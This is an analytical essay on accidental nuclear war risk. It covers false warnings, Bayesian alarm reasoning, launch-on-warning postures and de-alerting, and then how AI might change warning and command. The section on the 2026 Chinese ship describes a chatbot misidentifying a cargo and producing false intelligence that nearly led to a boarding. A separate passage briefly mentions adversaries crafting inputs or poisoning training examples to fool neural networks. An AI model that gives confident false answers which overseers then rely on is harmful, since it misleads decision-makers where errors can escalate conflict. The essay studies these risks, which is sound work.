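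Blair used this reasoning too, but his published figures are for intelligence reports of a coming terrorist attack. In "The Logic of Intelligence Failure", an article in Physics and Society's *FPS April 2004 Newsletter* (2004) that draws on his 1993 book, he assumed a 25% rate for both misses and false alarms, so each alarming report triples the odds of an attack. Starting from a probability of 0.1%, it takes seven such reports in a row to push the probability above 50%. He discussed missile warning without figures and was fairly hopeful about it. Russia's warning network had decayed since the Cold War, which made false alarms more likely, but he thought leaders who no longer regarded each other as enemies would probably disbelieve them.

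The illustrative error rates are also much more precise than a real government could know. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that there may be little evidence for such rates, which leaves the probabilities uncertain. Nobody has observed how the sensors perform in a real nuclear attack.

According to Blair's book, NORAD used a cruder rule that gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence would already count as positive, so one false indication from satellites or radars would be enough for a high-confidence warning. At the alarm rates of 1977 to 1983, a 13-day crisis would have included between two and nine initial alarms, any of which could have supplied the second indication if nobody explained it in time.

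Worse, NORAD feared sabotage, so its procedure in a crisis was to treat an unexplained sensor failure as evidence of attack. SAC's officers had made the same inference in 1961 when their telephone lines went dead.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. To them the rocket resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine, which might have been the start of an attack meant to blind Russia's defenses. The warning went up the chain of command before the rocket fell into the sea far from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

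Barrett and colleagues class this as roughly equivalent to the final American conference, at which a leader decides whether to launch. Skeptics doubt that Yeltsin came close to a decision. A single rocket would be an odd first strike, relations with Washington were good, and a president with political troubles at home had reasons to dramatize the event. The two views are partly compatible. The alarm may have reached the president, as Blair feared, and he may have disbelieved it because he had no reason to expect an attack, which would be consistent with Bayes' rule. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in a crisis.

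Blair worried more about the condition of Russian forces. In a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, he wrote that staff at the institute that designed the command system for Russia's land-based missiles went on strike for a day in February 1997 over unpaid wages. Three days later the defense minister warned that the missiles might become uncontrollable, though Blair acknowledged that the minister may partly have been seeking a bigger budget.

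### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Wallace and colleagues estimated in 1986 that, if both sides planned to launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Barrett and colleagues extended this into an estimate of annual risk. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that each one reaches a leader and the chance that the leader then launches, and added up the risks from the different routes to war. They took the alarm counts from earlier researchers and the warning rules for a crisis from Blair. They also used Blair's data on sensor failures to justify treating an unresolved alarm as a failed sensor.

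In the model, staff need about three and a half minutes on average to explain a false alarm, though some alarms take much longer. The chance that an alarm outlasts a decision time of *w* minutes is then *e*<sup>−*w*/3.5</sup>. Cutting the decision time from 20 minutes to three would raise the share of alarms still unexplained at the deadline from about 0.3% to about 40%.

Their median estimate of the chance of a mistaken launch was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would always dismiss a warning outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%. Based on the averages for the two cases, about half the risk came from crises, even though they considered one crisis every 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, most likely.

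These figures depend partly on very thin evidence. To estimate how often a leader would launch after a serious false alarm in calm times, Barrett and colleagues had one case, the Norwegian rocket, from which they calculated an average chance of one in three. For a crisis, they had no cases and assumed an average of one in two. The top of their range also looks too high, because at 7% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war from 1975, roughly when the modeled systems came into use, to 2026 would be under 3%. They advised readers to trust the trends more than the particular numbers, which seems right.

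The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each could believe that the other had done so. The submarines could still reach their targets, but both countries would have more time to check an alarm.

### Would taking missiles off alert help?

Blair wanted to abolish launch on warning and the silo-based missiles that depend on it. Under his plan, the United States would rely mainly on submarines, which can wait months for orders, and would spend first on command posts and communications that could survive an attack, even at the expense of new weapons. He also campaigned for de-alerting, which means making physical or procedural changes so that missiles take longer to launch. He criticized the 1990s agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries as symbolic, because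 it added no time to the launch procedure.

Defenders of the existing posture reply that launch on warning is optional. A directive Reagan signed said the United States would not "rely on" it irrevocably, but would leave Soviet planners unsure of the American response. Harold Brown, later Carter's defense secretary, had argued in 1970 that this uncertainty made an attack on the silos risky and unattractive. William Odom, a White House military adviser, objected in 1979 that the warning sensors were not good enough and that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

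Blair argued that what forces rehearse matters more than what a directive permits. In 2018 he wrote that exercises still put the president under pressure to decide within minutes, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to reduce its reliance on launch on warning. This gives good reason to doubt that the written policy removes the danger. It does not show that a president would give in to the pressure, and no American president has faced that decision for real.

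Re-alerting is a harder problem for Blair. If both countries had taken their missiles off alert and a crisis began, each might hurry to put them back on alert, fearing that the other would finish first. Each could also mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. Barrett and colleagues say that a major reason governments have not adopted many of these measures is that alert status is hard to verify. They examined a proposal by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, in which each side would secretly lower its alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never know when to strike. They estimated that having both sides off alert half the time would reduce the risk by about half.

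A race to re-alert is much less dangerous if submarines at sea can retaliate whatever happens to the silos. But they can do so only if someone survives to give the order, and Blair doubted that anyone would. It therefore makes sense to apply his remedies in sequence, building the durable command system before de-alerting.

Some defense specialists worry about the opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack as a false alarm. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* urges the United States to train warning crews for a real surprise attack. The Bayes example supports part of this concern, since someone who puts the chance of an attack at one in a million should dismiss the first alarm even when it is genuine. A country that plans to launch on warning could then lose its silo-based missiles, while a country that can safely retaliate later loses much less by waiting.

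### Who plans to launch on warning now?

As of September 2025, the American system still worked much as it had in the Cold War, according to Knight-Boyle. The president could order a launch on warning or wait for the warheads to land, and would probably have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair reported in 2018 that missile tests and launches by other countries had led officers to notify presidents of ambiguous threats several times in the previous decade, so presidents may now hear about alarms that once would not have reached them.

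Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows for nuclear use if Russia receives reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched against it or its allies. The National Security Archive interpreted Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia already had a posture of striking back on warning. China long kept its warheads apart from its missiles and expected to retaliate only after an attack. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, China is now building the satellites, radars and silos for launch on warning, which Chinese writers call an "early warning counterstrike".

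## What do these accounts predict when AI enters nuclear warning and command?

No government has announced that it lets AI order a nuclear launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists France, China, Britain and the United States as having ruled out AI in key decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia is not on his list. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions.

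Computers have helped sort early warning data since the 1960s, mostly by following if-then rules that people wrote. Machine learning software instead finds patterns in examples. Analysts expect militaries to try using it to detect missile launches faster, but there is little public evidence that any has done so.

Much more is known about AI elsewhere in the US military. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose technology the Pentagon plans to run on classified networks, partly to support decisions in the field. In August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its chatbot portal for ordinary staff, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command,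 told a conference that AI had sped up intelligence work enough to allow missions that were once impossible.

| Area | Publicly confirmed | Proposed or feared |
|---|---|---|
| Launch authority | No AI use; several governments have pledged human control | Automatic launch, to guarantee retaliation or to frighten an enemy |
| Early warning | Rule-based software | Machine learning that recognizes launches |
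| Decision support | US plans for AI on classified networks, not specifically nuclear | AI that assesses attacks or sets out options for a president |
| Intelligence | AI analysis in everyday US military use | AI judgments about whether an enemy is preparing to strike |

AI is therefore most established in the work furthest from the launch order. But that work still affects nuclear warning. Under the NORAD rule Blair described, a high-confidence warning required two indications, and strategic intelligence could supply one of them. If a similar rule still applies, a single sensor error could be enough to produce such a warning after a mistaken AI-assisted report of enemy preparations.

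### Why might AI make warning less safe?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green raised this worry early, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They argued that badly designed automation could make warning and command systems harder for their users to understand, and that automation copes poorly with situations its designers did not foresee. An enemy can also exploit neural networks, the basis of most recent AI, by crafting false data that they misidentify with high confidence or by tampering with the examples they learn from.

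Horowitz and colleagues cite Sagan and Blair on how wars escalate by accident. Connecting opaque software to Perrow's interactive complexity is an easy inference. When the moon set off the Thule radar in 1960, engineers could find the cause and keep the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. If a neural network made the same mistake, they might find no specific rule to change, and retraining the network could change how it handles cases it previously got right.

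The lack of data from real nuclear attacks makes this worse. Horowitz expects developers to train warning algorithms on simulated attacks instead. The false warning of November 1979 came from simulated attack data that had reached the live displays. A model trained only on simulations might well have classified that data as a real attack with high confidence.

AI could also tighten the coupling. Horowitz describes how armies using AI to fight at "machine speed" might make their opponents fear losing a conventional war before they had time to think. Those opponents might then adopt launch on warning, or let commanders fire nuclear weapons without asking first. This is close to Blair's reasoning about vulnerable command posts, although Horowitz does not draw it from Blair.

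He also gives the opposite argument, that faster detection could give leaders more time. On the American timeline, instant assessment would save at most the three minutes that warning crews now have. For missiles from a nearby submarine, saving all three would give leaders seven to ten minutes to decide instead of four to seven, a large gain. But AI would not remove the wait for a second type of sensor, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

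Shared models or data could cause a common-mode failure. Suppose a warning officer, an intelligence analyst and a presidential adviser all put their questions to the same model. If they agreed, the president would think three people had reached the same conclusion independently, when their agreement would be worth little more than one opinion. Buying models from eight companies reduces this risk less than it seems to, because the models learn from much of the same public text. This too is an inference from Perrow and Sagan.

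### Would the next Petrov trust the machine?

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles, eventually five of them. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and he knew that the system was new and that ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been far from certain, but he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

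Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, since officers above him could also have doubted the warning. But Soviet leaders feared an American attack that autumn and would have been ready to believe a confident report from the warning center.

AI could remove this check in two ways. A government that trusts its software may employ fewer watch officers, or none. Or it may keep the officers, but they may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz bases his concern about automation bias on psychologists' experiments, including some with pilots, rather than on the work of the accident theorists. The concern still fits Sagan's objection to redundancy, because an officer who relies on the machine is no longer an independent backup to it.

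More accurate software can therefore make the whole system less safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system produces 100 false alarms a year and officers fail to recognize one in 100 as false, so one gets through. New software cuts the false alarms to ten, but officers come to trust it and miss one in five, so two get through each year. Cutting false alarms tenfold makes the system safer only if the officers' miss rate rises less than tenfold.

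No published figures show which effect is larger in a warning center. Training can help, for instance by exposing officers to automation failures in exercises. But Petrov doubted the warning partly because he knew his equipment was new, and an officer whose system had been right for ten years would have had less reason to hesitate.

### Do the faults begin with the purchase?

In *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both accident theories study what military organizations do with software once they have it, and overlook its development. By the time the military receives the software, contractors have made most of the important safety decisions, often with little advice from the people who will use it. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

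The Pentagon has traditionally bought software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, coding, testing and use. Operators first try the product near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. An engineering psychologist told Ding that an early control screen for the Patriot air defense system was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the screen anyway because it had already spent the money.

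Ding tests his theory on four cases. Three are accidents: the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries hitting friendly aircraft in 2003, and the USS *John McCain* colliding with a tanker in 2017, which killed ten sailors. The fourth is the 2021 airlift from Kabul, where developers had kept revising the software with its users, which he argues reduced the danger. None of the four involved nuclear weapons, and one favorable case is not enough to show that developing software this way is reliably safer.

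He uses the false warning of 1979 to illustrate normal accident theory, as a case in which coincidences combined in a way nobody could have predicted. But the case may support his own theory better, because the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system for NORAD before the alarm.

General-purpose AI adds a difficulty to Ding's account because its developers may not know what it will be used for. A contractor building a screen for the Patriot missile system knows the screen's purpose, but a company selling a chatbot to the whole Pentagon cannot know that someone will use it to identify a ship's cargo.

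### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship, but the report was false, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the CNN story that revealed the episode on 18 September.

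Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) summarizes CNN's account of what went wrong. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials discovered the chatbot's part in the report only when they looked at it more closely shortly before the planned operation, when armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air.

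The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers are used to trusting documents in that format because they normally reflect an analyst's work. The formatting made a chatbot's guess look like a checked finding, which removed a clue that might have led someone to question it earlier.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of the sources described the boarding party and the other two described the aircraft. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked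 intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter cites public reports and calls the error a "potential" AI hallucination, so it does not confirm the story. According to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026), the letter also mentions reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. In China, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University on the danger of putting speed before verification.

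The incident happened outside nuclear command, and boarding a ship is far less serious than a nuclear exchange. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but China might only have protested. The incident is better evidence of how an AI error spreads through a military organization than of how close war was.

A high reliability theorist could point out that officials caught the error before anyone boarded. Whether the organization deserves credit depends on why they took a second look. If procedure required one before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though alarmingly late, but if one person happened to be curious, the United States was lucky. CNN's account does not settle which of these happened, but the inspectors general could.

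Normal accident theory explains less of it. An unchecked chatbot answer is an ordinary, avoidable failure, which Perrow would not have counted as a normal accident, and the operation was loosely coupled enough for commanders to call it off with aircraft already in flight. Sagan's emphasis on competing interests fits better. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued a strategy to speed up military use of AI and promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. An analyst in such an organization has good reason to use the new tools and produce reports quickly, and less reason to check them.

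Checking intelligence also requires people with the skills to do it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led an early Pentagon AI project, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. But in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he also says the targeting profession had declined so much over two decades that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

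Officials found the mistake because they still had time to reread the report. In Blair's account, a president told of incoming missiles might have six minutes to decide how to respond. The president would be unlikely to use that time to ask how an analyst had reached a conclusion about the enemy's intentions the week before.

### Could AI make nuclear forces safer?

Horowitz, a political scientist who has also run a Pentagon office on emerging technology, thinks many of the warnings assume that militaries will behave foolishly. He argues that commanders want weapons that work, test them heavily and dislike giving up control, and that tired or badly trained people cause accidents too. Citing Sagan, Perrow and Blair, he acknowledges that complex safeguards may fail or even make accidents more likely, but he says, as Perrow would have, that the cause would not be a lack of attention.

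Horowitz's main prediction is that countries confident they could retaliate after an attack will avoid dangerous uses of AI, while frightened ones will take more risks, as the Soviet Union did with its Perimeter system. But if Blair was right that command systems are the weak point, a country with invulnerable submarines can still be frightened. AI might add to the fear by helping enemies track submarines and mobile missiles, although Horowitz doubts they could track enough at once to risk an attack.

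He also expects experience to help, because people tend to trust a new technology too much, then too little, until their confidence matches its performance. This seems reasonable for tools that people use every day and can check. Warning crews can learn from false alarms, but they have never seen a real missile attack, so they cannot learn how often the software would miss one.

The history of false alarms suggests some good uses for AI. Nobody had told the radar crews about the Florida test launch in 1962 or the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Software that compared every alarm with launch notices, satellite orbits and known equipment faults might have explained both alarms within seconds.

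In the model by Barrett and colleagues, about 42% of false alarms remain unexplained after three minutes. If AI halved the average time that staff need to explain one, the figure would fall to 18%. A language model could also present the case against launching, which an aide under pressure might not dare to do. This would be safest if the software could only cast doubt on an alarm, never confirm one. Even then, it might persuade a president that a real attack was a false alarm, which would matter most for a country that could not retaliate later.

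### Which safeguards would help?

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz takes this as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding an unintended war. The agreement has no means of verification, and it covers only the final decision. If CNN's account of the Chinese ship is right, a person consulted the chatbot, a person sent out the report and officers planned the raid. Humans made every decision, so the incident would not have broken a similar pledge about boarding ships.

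The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a president's decision and to executing it. That wording covers warning and perhaps intelligence, but does not specify how much checking the human must do. Governments can also withdraw such pledges. In their letter, the senators criticize the Trump administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI. The framework issued with it had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from these same steps. The revocation does not show that anyone has done so, and Congress had separately made it US policy to require human action in carrying out nuclear orders.

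For accidents at sea or in the air, Horowitz suggests an agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, under which the American and Soviet navies discussed dangerous encounters. A similar forum for incidents involving autonomous systems would have suited the case of the Chinese ship if the boarding had gone ahead. Such a forum would do little about a false missile warning, because there would be no time to meet.

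Fail-safe reviews, in which experts with access to classified systems look for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by mistake, address more of the problem. One such search, a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s, exposed the Navy's vulnerable radio transmitter. Congress ordered a new review in the defense act for 2022. Reviewers could now trace where AI contributes to warning and intelligence, and check whether supposedly separate assessments depend on the same model. But Ding's argument implies that a review of finished systems comes late, and AI software may change several times a year. Reviewers would need to see each system before the military buys it and again after major updates.

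Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed in 2024 that governments borrow from civil nuclear safety, where regulators set a limit on acceptable risk and operators must show that their plants meet it. This would force a government to examine the whole path to a mistaken launch, including the software and the people checking it. But it is hard to prove that a system meets the limit. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in ten million uses would therefore take about 30 million tests without a failure, all resembling a real crisis, which nobody knows how to simulate.

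Even the nuclear power industry has found it hard to estimate accident risk. American regulators use a benchmark of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of a little over 20,000 years and had five core meltdowns, counting three at Fukushima, or about one every 4,000 years. Nuclear command has far less operating experience to correct its estimates with. Risk calculations would probably be more useful for comparing designs, such as whether adding a second model from a different supplier improves safety more than giving a human two extra minutes to think.
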